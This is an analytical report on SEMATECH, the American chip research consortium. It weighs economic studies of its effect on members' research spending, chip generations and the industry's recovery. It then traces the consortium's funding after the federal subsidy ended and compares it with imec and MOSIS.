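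### What nonmembers told GAO

For its 1992 review, GAO interviewed senior executives at ten American chipmakers outside SEMATECH, including Analog Devices, Dallas Semiconductor and Xilinx. Cypress was also one of the ten, so the interviews are not entirely independent of Rodgers's complaints.

Most of these companies had stayed out mainly because of the minimum dues. Their executives generally reported slight benefits at best for their own companies, but half thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. Both answers can be true if most of the gains went to members and toolmakers.

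GAO conducted its review between June 1991 and August 1992, shortly before and after SEMATECH loosened its terms, so nonmembers had had little time to benefit from the change. The share-price evidence that Flamm and Wang describe suggests nonmembers did gain something.

Four executives from nonmember companies said that SEMATECH could help them most by sharing information about its research or giving them access to seminars, workshops and technical papers. By early 1990 SEMATECH had already held more than 150 workshops, seminars and advisory meetings and circulated 200 technical documents to its members, according to Mayer. Including a few nonmembers would have added little to the cost.

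GAO suggested an associate membership that would let small companies take part in some of the programme. It was unsure whether lower dues would persuade them to join, and it repeated the warning about free riding. Lower dues could also have tempted full members to switch. SEMATECH could have prevented that by limiting associate membership to companies with less than, say, $100 million in sales, for which the minimum dues were a special burden.

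It is harder to tell whether SEMATECH left small chipmakers worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose a new machine would have gone on sale in January 1991 without SEMATECH, and that SEMATECH members had exclusive access to it for the first year. If SEMATECH's money made the machine available a year early, members would have gotten it in January 1990 and other chipmakers in January 1991. The others would have lost ground to members but waited no longer for the machine than without SEMATECH. If the money saved only six months, members would have gotten it in July 1990 and the others in July 1991, six months later than without SEMATECH. The harm therefore depended on how much time each project saved, and neither GAO nor Rodgers gives that figure.

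The strongest evidence that large established firms used SEMATECH for their own benefit is in its membership terms. Members kept a minimum fee that excluded many small chipmakers, and until 1991 they reserved the results of partly publicly funded research for themselves. The research agenda also came to suit large members better than small ones, but the decline of American toolmakers and SEMATECH's limited budget explain that change at least as well as large firms' self-interest does.

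## What do the economic studies say SEMATECH achieved?

Economists have found some evidence that SEMATECH let its members spend less on research for the same results, and that it helped the whole industry introduce new generations of chips faster. They have not shown that it caused American chipmakers' recovery after 1987. The evidence is thin for such a prominent programme. In 2003, Flamm and Wang found only three studies of SEMATECH that could be called rigorous, and they had serious doubts about the best known.

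### Research spending by members

In that study, Irwin and Klenow weighed two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Under the commitment hypothesis, it got members to fund research with large spillovers that each would otherwise have left to others, so their total research spending would rise. Under the sharing hypothesis, members had been paying separately for much the same research, and SEMATECH let them do it once and share the results, so their total spending would fall.

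Irwin and Klenow think the government has a reason to subsidise the research under the commitment hypothesis, because of the spillovers, but not under the sharing hypothesis, because companies already want to avoid paying for the same work 14 times.

To make the idea precise, Irwin and Klenow measure SEMATECH's value to a member by how much of the member's own research it could replace. They define a member's effective research as

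RE = RI + (1 + λ)θRS

Here RI is what the member spends on its own research, RS is the total dues of all members, λ is the subsidy rate and θ is how useful SEMATECH's research is to that member. If the government matches dues dollar for dollar, λ is 1. If a dollar of SEMATECH's research is worth as much to the member as ten cents of its own research, θ is 0.1.

Suppose 14 members of equal size each pay 1 percent of their sales. Their combined dues equal 14 percent of one member's sales, and the federal match doubles this to 28 percent. SEMATECH's research is worth 28θ percent of sales to each member. If it is a perfect substitute for the member's own research, the member can cut its own research by that amount and know as much as before. It still pays dues of 1 percent, so its total research spending falls by (28θ − 1) percent of sales.

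Membership therefore pays once θ exceeds 1/28, or about 0.04, which means a company could gain from joining even if each dollar of SEMATECH's research was worth only four cents to it. A θ of 0.36 would have made SEMATECH's research worth 10 percent of sales, about what members spent on research before they joined. Members could then have closed their own laboratories, but they continued to do most of their research themselves, so θ must have been well below 0.36.

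Irwin and Klenow looked for the effect in the financial records of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, a total of 689 yearly observations. They included only companies whose main business was semiconductors, which excluded eight of the 14 founding members, including IBM and AT&T. The six that remained were Intel, Texas Instruments, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic.

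Simple averages suggest that SEMATECH did not increase its members' research. Members spent 10.5 percent of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards, while nonmembers went from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. But the nonmembers' average may have risen because new companies that did a lot of research had entered the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own past. They also allowed for each company's age, its research spending in the previous year and changes that affected the whole industry.

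By one estimate, SEMATECH membership reduced research spending by roughly 1.4 percent of sales. In 1991 the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6 percent of sales. Without the reduction, they would have spent 12 percent, or $2.5 billion. SEMATECH therefore saved them an estimated $300 million a year and reduced research spending across the whole sample, including nonmembers, by 9 percent. The calculation assumes that SEMATECH had no effect on chip sales or on what nonmembers spent.

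Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Only five replied. Three said it had made no difference, and two said it had let them spend less.

In the formula, a fall in research spending equal to 1.4 percent of sales corresponds to a θ of about 0.09. Each dollar SEMATECH spent would have replaced about nine cents of a typical member's own research, or $1.20 across 14 members. The members paid only half of that dollar. Without the subsidy, they would have paid the full dollar for the same $1.20 in savings, and would have lost money if the consortium had fewer than 12 members. These figures are rough, since members were not equal in size and the largest paid less than 1 percent of sales. But they show how much a consortium's value can depend on the number of members, even when the research is only slightly useful to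 each.

Usefulness also varied among companies. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the companies that left SEMATECH had low values of θ. If so, the average θ was higher among those that stayed, which may help explain why they kept paying after the subsidy ended.

Irwin and Klenow's results are much less informative about outcomes other than research spending. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales compared with those of nonmembers, but the sharing hypothesis predicts a rise equal to the research saving, which was only 1.4 percent, so most of the increase must have had another cause. Members also invested slightly more in plant and equipment, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their output per worker grew by 13.1 percent a year after 1988, up from 9.6 percent, while nonmembers' growth stayed at about 9 percent. However, productivity varied so much from year to year that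 Irwin and Klenow could not attribute the difference to membership.

### Problems with the estimate

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and reran the analysis with a later version of the same software, but they could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that the published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets.

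Even with the swap corrected, the main problem was that the result depended on how much weight each company received. When large companies counted for more, Flamm and Wang found that membership reduced research spending by 1.53 percent of sales, as Irwin and Klenow had reported. When all companies counted equally, the published figure was 1.04 percent, but Flamm and Wang got 0.01 percent. Any saving seems to have come mainly from the largest members.

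The companies in the sample were also hard to compare. Only 11 of the 71 made a broad range of chips, and six of those were the SEMATECH members, which left five similar non-members to compare them with. Another 27 made specialised chips, 10 designed chips but did not manufacture them, and 11 made simple components such as single transistors. The remaining 12 did not make semiconductors.

Flamm and Wang removed the least suitable companies, added 46 others and extended the data to 1998. The table gives their estimates of how membership changed research spending, in percentage points of sales. In the last column, companies with more assets count for more.

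| Companies compared | Data to | All companies equal | Larger companies count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 71 | 1993 | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Broad chipmakers only | 1993 | −0.21 | −1.29 |
| Broad and specialised chipmakers | 1993 | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| The same, plus design firms | 1993 | +0.07 | −1.21 |
| Broad chipmakers only, enlarged sample | 1998 | +1.24 | −2.28 |
| Broad and specialised, enlarged sample | 1998 | −3.96 | −2.25 |
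| The same, plus design firms, enlarged sample | 1998 | −6.53 | −3.70 |

The estimates in the last column are all reductions, but the largest is three times the smallest. Those in the column before it range from a modest increase to a reduction equal to more than half of a typical company's research spending. Flamm and Wang also tried a method that corrects a bias in the original analysis that arises because a company's spending in one year depends partly on its spending the year before. The results were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

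Adding more data made the estimate less precise, although it would normally do the opposite. Flamm and Wang suspected that SEMATECH's effect had changed over time, as might be expected of a consortium that started slowly and then changed its plans, so they let the estimated effect differ between periods. 1998 stood out because research spending jumped across the industry but rose less among members. Flamm and Wang speculate that members could limit their increases because SEMATECH's earlier work had put them ahead, or because new foreign members had brought in more money.

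They ran a similar test on equipment and materials suppliers. Members of SEMATECH's suppliers' association generally spent slightly more on research than non-members, but again the difference could be due to chance.

Flamm and Wang accept, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. That is a reasonable reading of the table for large members. The figure of $300 million a year is much less certain, because it depends on one choice of companies and weights, and other choices give quite different results.

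### What lower spending means

Even an accurate estimate would not settle whether SEMATECH deserved public money. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *No Thanks For Sharing*, presented Irwin and Klenow's result as a sign that the government was subsidising research that companies would have done anyway. Flamm and Wang object on several grounds to drawing such conclusions from a fall in spending.

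A fall in research spending does not rule out the commitment hypothesis, because members could have committed themselves to joint research and still spent less overall. Companies do research partly to take business from their rivals, and they have less reason to do so if they plan their research together to maximise their joint profit. Economic models therefore predict that joint planning will raise research spending when much of the benefit spills over to other firms, and reduce it when little does.

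Flamm and Wang also question the assumption that SEMATECH's research could simply replace a member's own. Shared research may instead make private research worth doing. Suppose two chipmakers need the same $60 million of preliminary work before each can start a $60 million project of its own, and each project would bring in $100 million. A company working alone would spend $120 million to earn $100 million, so neither would start. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $90 million and makes a profit. Total research spending rises from nothing to $180 million, even though the companies cooperated only to avoid duplication. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that their analysis becomes more complicated if the two kinds of research complement each other.

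When shared research replaces private research, lower spending can be a benefit. If 14 companies would each have spent $10 million on testing the same machine, a single shared $10 million test saves $130 million, and every company learns as much as before. Irwin and Klenow agree that such a saving is efficient, but they disagree with Flamm and Wang about whether it can justify a subsidy.

Flamm and Wang cite a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow that an inventor may do too little research even when rivals can copy nothing. The inventor usually cannot charge each customer the full value of the invention, so society gains more from it than the inventor does. Economists later showed that research spending can also be too high, for example when several companies race for the same patent. Flamm and Wang conclude that the case for a subsidy depends on the details of the industry.

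They are right that Irwin and Klenow's rule is too simple, but their objection does not show that SEMATECH needed $100 million a year. The consortium's founding offers a stronger argument for federal money. Clark McFadden thought the companies would not have formed SEMATECH without the government. If he was right, public money may have been necessary to start the sharing, even though the companies stood to gain from it. That would support a subsidy in the early years more than a permanent one.

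### Gains to members and to other companies

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the benefits from collaboration*, calculated a rate of return to member companies on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. Such work was unusual; Link and Finan, in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, noted a conspicuous absence of detailed case studies of what companies gain from joint research.

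Researchers who study completed projects can trace a benefit to a particular machine or method, which they cannot do by comparing company accounts. But completed projects may be better than average, since the sample leaves out any that SEMATECH abandoned or that were still running late. Link and colleagues also did not estimate the return to society, so their work cannot show whether taxpayers got good value.

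SEMATECH made much larger claims. Nearly 20 years after its founding, one of its strategists told a conference that members were earning 540 percent a year on their investment and had received $2 billion in value over the previous five years, according to the trade publication Silicon Semiconductor. The strategist was recommending SEMATECH's model to other industries, so these claims are best treated as advertising.

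John Horrigan's 1996 doctoral dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarise, used event studies to test whether companies' share prices moved unusually when SEMATECH made technical announcements. Share prices rose strongly at members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T. They hardly moved at members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices. Horrigan also found some evidence of gains at companies outside SEMATECH, which suggests that its research had spillovers.

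The contrast among members makes economic sense. If every chipmaker's costs fall at the same time, competition pushes prices down and chip buyers get most of the benefit. SEMATECH's computer company members were among those buyers, so a study of chipmakers' accounts may miss much of SEMATECH's value. The six members in Irwin and Klenow's data were all primarily chipmakers, and included none of the computer companies that did well in Horrigan's study.

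Share prices, however, are an indirect measure because they reflect what investors expected on the day, and investors may have misjudged technical news. SEMATECH's budget was also tiny compared with the business of IBM or AT&T, so the strong effect of its announcements on their shares is surprising. Other news about the computer industry may account for some of that effect.

### Faster generations of chips

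SEMATECH may have done more for the industry through planning than through its own laboratory. In 1992 a federal advisory committee on semiconductors held a workshop to set goals for manufacturing technology. SEMATECH then led the effort to turn such goals into a regular industry plan, called a roadmap. Chipmakers and their suppliers worked out together which technologies the next generation of chips would need, when each had to be ready, and which problems were likely to delay everything else.

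A new generation of chips needs many improvements at once. Printing finer lines requires a better lithography machine, but also new films, etching machines and measuring instruments, usually from different companies. If a toolmaker is ready two years before the others, chipmakers have no use for its machine yet, and if it is late, it delays everyone. A common timetable reduces both risks.

SEMATECH's strategy from 1992 was to cut the time between technology generations from three years to two. According to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, the 1994 roadmap still had a three-year interval, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap used a two-year interval for the generations that followed. If each generation halves the cost of a transistor, then over six years the cost falls to a quarter with a three-year cycle (two generations)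 and to an eighth with a two-year cycle (three generations).

Chip prices did begin to fall faster. Adjusted for quality improvements, the price of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, fell by about 40 percent a year between 1991 and 1995 and by 62 percent a year over the next four years. For DRAMs, the annual decline rose from 8 to 53 percent. Flamm attributes roughly half of the late-1990s fall in microprocessor prices to cheaper manufacturing and the rest to better designs and other causes. The shorter cycle accounts for between a sixth and a third of the part due to manufacturing, or about 8 to 17 percent of the total fall. Flamm considers this an underestimate, because finer lines also make chips faster.

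Even 8 percent of such a large fall would have been valuable to computer buyers. But the estimate measures the effect of the shorter cycle, and SEMATECH was only one possible cause of the shortening. Flamm notes that global competition was growing and that introducing new technology sooner was a logical response. Companies later called for a return to a slower pace, but this failed because none of them wanted to slow down while its rivals carried on. The same rivalry might have shortened the cycle without a roadmap. Flamm was also judging a programme he had helped to shape, as one of the federal officials behind the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

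Still, the timing fits, and SEMATECH had adopted the two-year goal before the industry reached it. The roadmap depended on the 1984 antitrust exemption and on bringing nearly all the important chipmakers and suppliers together, but it didn't need a shared fab.

### Studies of other consortia

Japan has provided the best data on research consortia, because its government sponsored so many. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), by Branstetter and Sakakibara, examined well over a hundred that started between 1980 and 1992, comparing how many patents participants and similar companies took out in the relevant technologies. In the strictest comparison, participants gained about 5 percent more patents. Consortia did better when they concentrated on basic research and when their members already worked on similar technologies. There was weaker evidence that they did worse when members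 sold competing products. The amount of money made surprisingly little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more, though they admit that their figures for research spending may be poor. Their earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that participants often spent more on research and also got more out of it.

Their results on American consortia are similar. Sakakibara and Branstetter (2002), in *Measuring the Impact of ATP-Funded Research Consortia on Research Productivity*, studied joint projects under the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, which supported early-stage industrial research. A company's patents rose by nearly 8 percent for each additional consortium it joined in a year. Large companies with big research budgets seemed to gain the most. Sakakibara and Branstetter warn that they had little information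 on small private companies, and their data ended in 1995, before most of the projects had finished. The programme commissioned the study.

These results give mixed hints about SEMATECH. Its members worked on similar technologies, which should have helped, but many of them were direct competitors and most of its research was applied rather than basic. About 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Patents would be a poor measure of its success, because a better way to maintain an etching machine can raise a fab's yield without leading to a patent.

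Econometric work on SEMATECH itself appears to have stopped with Flamm and Wang, and more recent studies cover other consortia or chip research as a whole. *Japanese firms increased their productivity in robot technology R&D by 13 percent* (2019), published by the think tank ITIF, summarises a study of Japanese robot consortia in which companies became 13 percent more productive in research after taking part. *Sparking Innovation* (2020), published by the chip industry's trade association, SIA, estimates that each federal dollar spent on semiconductor research added $16.50 to the American economy. The association paid for the analysis and had an interest in more federal funding. More importantly, the figure is an average for all federal chip research, and SEMATECH could have performed far better or far worse.

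### The recovery of American chipmakers

Many people judge SEMATECH by what happened to the industry. American chipmakers had lost market share for years before it was founded, and they regained some of it afterwards. CSIS credits the consortium with helping to revive both the chipmakers and their suppliers. One member company told Irwin and Klenow that SEMATECH was "a key ingredient in the resurgence" of the industry. Flamm and Wang report that most people in the industry give it some of the credit.

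Irwin and Klenow name three other changes from about the same time that may explain most of the recovery, including a sharp fall in the dollar and a semiconductor trade agreement between the United States and Japan. The weaker dollar made American chips cheaper for foreign buyers and Japanese chips more expensive for American ones, and the agreement weakened Japanese competition. Both helped American chipmakers whether or not they belonged to SEMATECH or used its research.

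The third change was that the market shifted from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, toward microprocessors. Such a shift can raise a country's overall market share even if its companies' share of each product stays the same. For example, if American companies have 80 percent of microprocessor sales and 20 percent of memory sales, their share of the combined market rises from 32 to 44 percent when microprocessors grow from a fifth of that market to two-fifths. According to Flamm, microprocessors grew from 29 percent of the value of American chip shipments in 1995 to more than 46 percent in 2004.

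The timing is also evidence against SEMATECH being the main cause of the industry's recovery. Profits began to recover in 1988, when the consortium was still building its fab and had barely begun to fund toolmakers. Savings from avoiding duplicate research could have come sooner, but Irwin and Klenow point out that they would have been too small to explain the recovery. The shorter cycle between chip generations came in the second half of the 1990s, too late to explain it.

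SEMATECH could still have contributed after 1990, when better American machines and common standards began to reach production lines. A weak dollar does not improve a fab's yield, and the equipment improvements that GAO described were real. But all these changes affected the same companies in the same few years, and no one has separated their effects. The evidence supports at most the claim that SEMATECH helped a recovery that was already under way.

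### Entry by new firms

None of these studies measured whether SEMATECH helped or hindered new companies trying to enter the chip industry. Irwin and Klenow accounted for each company's age, but only to explain figures such as its research spending and profits.

Flamm and Wang discuss, in theory, how shared research could draw new companies into the industry. If it lowers members' costs, their profits rise, which attracts new companies. The new companies' own research then offsets some of the older companies' cuts in research spending. Effective research across the industry could therefore rise even if each member spends less.

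In their model, however, every company belongs to the consortium, including newcomers. SEMATECH's minimum dues kept many small chipmakers out, and its members got new machines first. A newcomer outside the consortium might have found it harder to enter the market because its rivals' costs had fallen while its own had not. Better machines and spillovers would have made entry easier once they reached nonmembers, and theory alone cannot show which effect was larger.

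The data in these studies would be a poor guide to SEMATECH's effect on the entry of new chipmakers. Irwin and Klenow and Flamm and Wang all used Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies, so start-ups that failed before selling shares to the public never appear in their data. To measure the effect on entry, a researcher would need a count of new chipmakers that included the failures, and a way to compare parts of the industry that relied heavily on SEMATECH's work with parts that did not.

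The growth of design firms would complicate any such comparison. They made up 19 of the 46 companies that Flamm and Wang added to the sample. Design firms don't need a fab, so SEMATECH's work on equipment would have affected them mainly through the prices and quality their manufacturers could offer.

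## What happened to shared chip facilities when public funding fell?

SEMATECH operated for 19 years after its federal subsidy ended. It became an international consortium and moved much of its work from Texas to New York in return for state money. In 2015, after some of its largest members left, a university absorbed it. imec, a shared research centre in Belgium, built up a large income from industry but kept receiving public money. MOSIS, an American service that puts many customers' chip designs on one wafer, came to rely mainly on fees and still served universities and small companies.

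### A subsidy with no agreed end

The Defense Department planned to pay half of SEMATECH's costs for five years, through fiscal 1992. The member companies would later take over the entire cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech* (1988). But as the five years were ending, GAO found that the government had no criteria for deciding when to stop funding SEMATECH, and congressional committees were recommending another $100 million for the next year.

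DARPA proposed to end SEMATECH's grant after a final $80 million in fiscal 1993. It would then spend $80 million a year on whichever chip manufacturing projects best met the Defense Department's needs, and SEMATECH could compete for the money with universities and individual companies. DARPA reasoned that a consortium run by industry for industry's needs should depend mainly on industry. SEMATECH's officials feared that they would have to replace research that members could use in two or three years with work that would have no practical use until much later.

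GAO listed several other tests the government could use to decide whether to keep funding SEMATECH. One was whether American chipmakers had caught up with the Japanese in equipment, costs and yields, and whether SEMATECH's planned projects promised a high return. By that test the government would probably have kept paying in 1992, since American yields were still lower. Another was whether more funding would keep or create manufacturing jobs in the United States. GAO thought this would be hard to judge because SEMATECH's members were building fabs abroad and developing chips with foreign competitors.

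SEMATECH's officials suggested that the government keep paying until one of the largest members left because it no longer got enough in return. This would have been a poor test because it ignored smaller members, two of which had already announced that they were leaving, and let companies that benefited from the subsidy decide when it should end. It would also have ended public funding just as the consortium was losing one of its main sources of private income.

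The remaining option was to keep matching the members' payments but to lower the government's share every year. If members pay a total of M and the government covers a share s of the budget, the budget is

M/(1 − s)

If members pay $100 million a year, cutting the government's share from 50 to 40 percent reduces the budget from $200 million to $167 million, a loss of $33 million. Cutting the share from 10 percent to zero reduces the budget by only $11 million. Cutting the share by equal percentage points therefore removes the most money at the start, when the consortium has had the least time to adjust. Reducing the federal payment by $20 million a year would spread the loss evenly over five years.

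### How SEMATECH gave up the grant

Congress extended the subsidy for four years. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal appropriation, by then $90 million a year. According to *DOE Reaches 1,000 CRADA Goal*, a news column from that October, its members would keep paying $90 million, and it would compete for federal research grants to replace the appropriation. DARPA had proposed a similar arrangement two years earlier.

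The last subsidy was for fiscal 1996, which ended that September. Flamm and Wang write that the two sides agreed to end the subsidies. Gordon Moore gave the companies more of the credit at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003). He said they had decided it was not appropriate to ask for more, which surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own". *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) notes that the industry had recovered and that Congress had become more sceptical of helping particular industries. The timing partly supports Moore's account, since a Senate committee had approved another $90 million in August 1994, shortly before SEMATECH's announcement.

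By the end, the federal government had contributed about $850 million and the members slightly more. The table shows how SEMATECH's yearly budget changed, using estimates by Ham and colleagues.

| Fiscal years | Yearly budget | Federal share | Left for members to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–94 | $200 million | 50% | $100 million |
| 1995–96 | $180 million | 50% | $90 million |
| 1997–98 | $160 million | 0% | $160 million |

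The last row includes SEMATECH's new international programmes, to which foreign companies contributed. Tech Monitor put the budget at $125 million before SEMATECH expanded those programmes in 1998. Even at $125 million, members were paying more than before. If the ten remaining American members paid all of it, their average bill rose from $9 million to $12.5 million a year.

SEMATECH's member companies would have had to pay twice as much to maintain its budget without the federal subsidy. Instead, SEMATECH began cutting its budget in 1995, before the subsidy ended. By then it did most of its equipment work at toolmakers' own sites, so it depended less on its fab in Austin.

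The subsidy fell from $90 million to nothing in one year, but SEMATECH had about two years' warning. Members also had to give notice before leaving, which would have steadied its private income during the change.

The members' decision to keep paying is good evidence that SEMATECH was worth the cost to them, but not that they had needed a subsidy for so long. David Mowery, an economist at the symposium, thought federal money had been an important catalyst at the outset, but asked whether a shorter grant or a long-term loan would have worked as well.

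### What the members chose to pay for

SEMATECH also looked for more companies to share its costs. Moore called its failure to attract American ones a disappointment, since the number of US chip companies had grown rapidly but essentially none had joined. GAO had argued that small firms should get some access because public money was involved, and this argument carried less weight once the subsidy ended.

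Foreign chipmakers did join, attracted first by the work on larger wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of the 200-millimetre wafers then in use, so a fab can make more chips at once, but it needs new machines for almost every step. Ham and colleagues report that developing these machines was likely to cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and found that the cost of helping toolmakers outweighed the benefit of being first.

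In late 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative, with 13 member companies, seven of them foreign. Early plans called for a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the companies agreed to pay only about $2 million each for the first 18 months. The initiative rented clean-room space from SEMATECH and tested new machines, but it paid nothing towards developing them.

Toolmakers therefore took on nearly all the risk. Some spent $25 million or more on each machine to meet the chipmakers' timetable. Then the chip market slumped, and chipmakers got more out of their existing fabs and postponed building new ones. The toolmakers that had tried hardest to meet the timetable were worse off than those that had ignored it, because they were unlikely to sell many of their new machines before 2002. The chipmakers lost little because they hadn't put in much money. SEMATECH had previously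 used federal money to help toolmakers pay for new machines.

Private funding does not always shift risk onto suppliers in this way. Selete, a Japanese consortium with the same purpose, was also funded entirely by chipmakers' dues. It spent about $56 million a year, more than twice as much as the American initiative, and it paid for test wafers and helped develop machines. When the market slumped, its members were left paying for an expensive clean room they did not yet need.

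In 1999 SEMATECH merged into International SEMATECH, the subsidiary that had admitted foreign companies the year before. Some former supporters of SEMATECH in government had objected that these companies would benefit from research American taxpayers had helped to fund. In response, SEMATECH required foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from that research, and did not guarantee them licences to its patents.

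Relying on new members also carried financial risks. Tech Monitor reported that Samsung and LG Semicon, which had belonged to the 300mm initiative, stayed out of International SEMATECH because of South Korea's financial crisis.

### New York's money

Public money returned in 2003, from New York State. The state had lost the competition for SEMATECH's headquarters in 1988, despite offering a package worth about $150 million. *Governor* (2003), a University at Albany press release, reports that New York agreed to put $210 million over five years into a SEMATECH research centre in Albany, and that the consortium and its members committed $193 million. New York's share was 52 percent, slightly more than the federal government's had been. Most of the state's money was for construction and equipment, and the centre's main task was to prepare for EUV lithography.

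In 2007 New York's legislature passed a bill to provide another $300 million over five years, and International SEMATECH agreed to move its headquarters to Albany. In return, the consortium promised $410 million according to the New York State Assembly's *Silver And Capital District Assembly Members Announce Passage Of Bill Securing SEMATECH's* (2007), but $300 million according to SSTI's *Deal's Impact on Texas Operations Remains Unclear*.

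Texas gave SEMATECH about $80 million in 2004 to try to keep it in the state, according to Area Development's *Sematech Moves Two Chip Programs to Albany, New York* (2010). New York responded in 2010 by offering at least $20 million to attract more of the consortium's programmes. SEMATECH's manufacturing subsidiary arranged to move to Albany in January 2011, according to GlobeSt's *Microchip Consortium Finalizes Move from TX* (2010).

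The states had different aims from the federal government. DARPA had wanted American companies to make better chips, wherever in the country they made them. New York's politicians wanted jobs near Albany, and the 2007 agreement was supposed to create 450 of them within three years. SEMATECH could now earn money by moving, even though moving did not in itself make its research more useful to its members.

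### The departure of the largest members

Intel confirmed in March 2015 that it had left SEMATECH. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC left too, and in May a state university, SUNY Polytechnic Institute, took over the consortium, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*. A notice from the Department of Justice (2015) records the departure of Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2015), from that July, lists ten more departures, including Qualcomm and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas.

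The ten included suppliers of materials, measuring instruments and design software, so SEMATECH's membership was much more varied than in 1987. The July notice also named three new members. SEMATECH's name and some of its research survived at the university, but companies would now sign up for individual projects instead of jointly running a consortium.

An anonymous former member blamed state funding, telling Semiconductor Engineering that the move to a partnership with New York had reduced the industry members' authority and that they then stopped collaborating effectively. But the companies had been working with New York since 2003, so state money alone cannot explain why they left in 2015. Intel, Samsung and TSMC also belonged to imec, which received public money. They may have objected to losing control, or found SEMATECH less useful.

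An analyst quoted in SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?* argued that chipmakers had less reason to pool their money because the three or four large ones left could each spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project. The surviving toolmakers were also large, and did not want to share their discoveries. When chipmakers did pool money to develop EUV lithography, they gave it directly to ASML, the Dutch company developing the machines.

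SEMATECH was especially vulnerable to losing a large member because dues depended on company size and Intel was its leading financial supporter. Charging by size makes membership affordable for small companies, but it also makes them depend on large ones staying. Suppose four members pay $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. If the largest leaves, the other three must each pay two-thirds more to keep the same budget, which raises the smallest member's dues from $10 million to nearly $17 million.

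New York's investment outlasted the consortium. SUNY (2022) described the Albany site as the only complete university-based fab for 300-millimetre wafers, with partners such as IBM and Samsung. In 2024, the site was still valuable enough for the NSTC to choose it for its EUV centre (CSIS, *Albany NanoTech's Potential to Support the National Semiconductor Technology Center*).

### How imec combined public and private money

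imec opened in 1984 with the government of Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, paying for all of its work. By 2024 about 75 percent of its funding came from industry. Its revenue that year was €1.034 billion, according to SEMI, a trade association for chip suppliers, so the remaining quarter would have been worth about €260 million. The public share fell mainly because imec earned more from companies, while governments continued to pay.

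Imec does much of its research in what it calls industrial affiliation programmes, each covering one subject, such as stacking chips. A company typically pays an entry fee for access to imec's existing knowledge and a yearly fee for new research. As 3D InCites describes, partners' engineers work alongside imec's staff, much as assignees did at SEMATECH.

Partners in an imec programme can generally use the shared results, but cannot stop other partners from using them. They co-own some of the results their engineers help produce. A company that wants results for itself can pay imec for a separate project. Imec also sells training and licences.

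Suppose ten companies each pay €3 million a year for a €30 million imec programme. Each can use all of the shared research for a tenth of its cost. If one also wants a private project costing €5 million, it pays the full cost and keeps the results. Companies do not have to agree on everything imec does, because they can join one programme and ignore another. At SEMATECH, by contrast, dues paid for a common programme, and three early members left after the programme moved away from the research they wanted.

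Imec's location may also have helped. Most large chip research centres are in places with powerful local chipmakers and tend to support them, but Belgium has none. Imec's chief executive, Luc Van den hove, told an interviewer that this had given imec a reputation as the "Switzerland of semiconductors" (The Republic of Agora, 2024). He had an interest in promoting that image, but imec's customers seem to agree with him. By 2015 its partners included Intel, Samsung, TSMC, Micron and GlobalFoundries, each of which competes with at least one of the others.

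Public money still helps imec buy equipment that its partners share. In 2025 imec signed a grant agreement with the Chips Joint Undertaking, the European Union's chip research partnership, for a project called NanoIC. The project adds advanced machines to imec's pilot line, a small production line for testing new methods. ASML also agreed to install equipment there.

imec has more than 600 industrial partners, according to Silicon Saxony's *imec*, a profile by a German industry association. They include start-ups, but the total does not show how much influence small partners have, since a firm that buys one service may count the same as Intel. imec also helps to run Europractice, which gives European universities and small companies cheaper access to chip production and has relied on EU support. Its large industrial income has therefore not removed the need for public help for small users.

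### How MOSIS made chips for small users

MOSIS began in 1981 at the University of Southern California with DARPA funding. It built on an experiment at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where the computer scientist Lynn Conway had collected chip designs from students at about a dozen universities and arranged for a fab to make them together.

A small batch of chips is expensive mainly because of the preparation. The fab needs a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and the set costs about the same whether it holds one design or 40. MOSIS checks its customers' designs, combines them on one set of masks and pays a commercial fab to make the wafers. It then has the wafers cut and sends each customer its chips.

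Suppose the masks cost $100,000, the wafers cost $20,000, and packaging costs each customer $1,000. A customer working alone pays $121,000. If 40 customers with designs of equal size share the masks and wafers, each pays $3,000 plus $1,000 for packaging, or $4,000 in total. Customers with designs of different sizes can pay by area, so a student project that fills 1 percent of the space would cost $1,200 and a start-up's design that fills 10 percent would cost $12,000, plus packaging in each case.

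If customers fill only half of a shared wafer, each must pay twice as much as on a full one, unless the organisers wait for more designs or someone else pays the difference. A subsidy is therefore especially useful at the start, when there are too few customers to fill wafers on a regular schedule.

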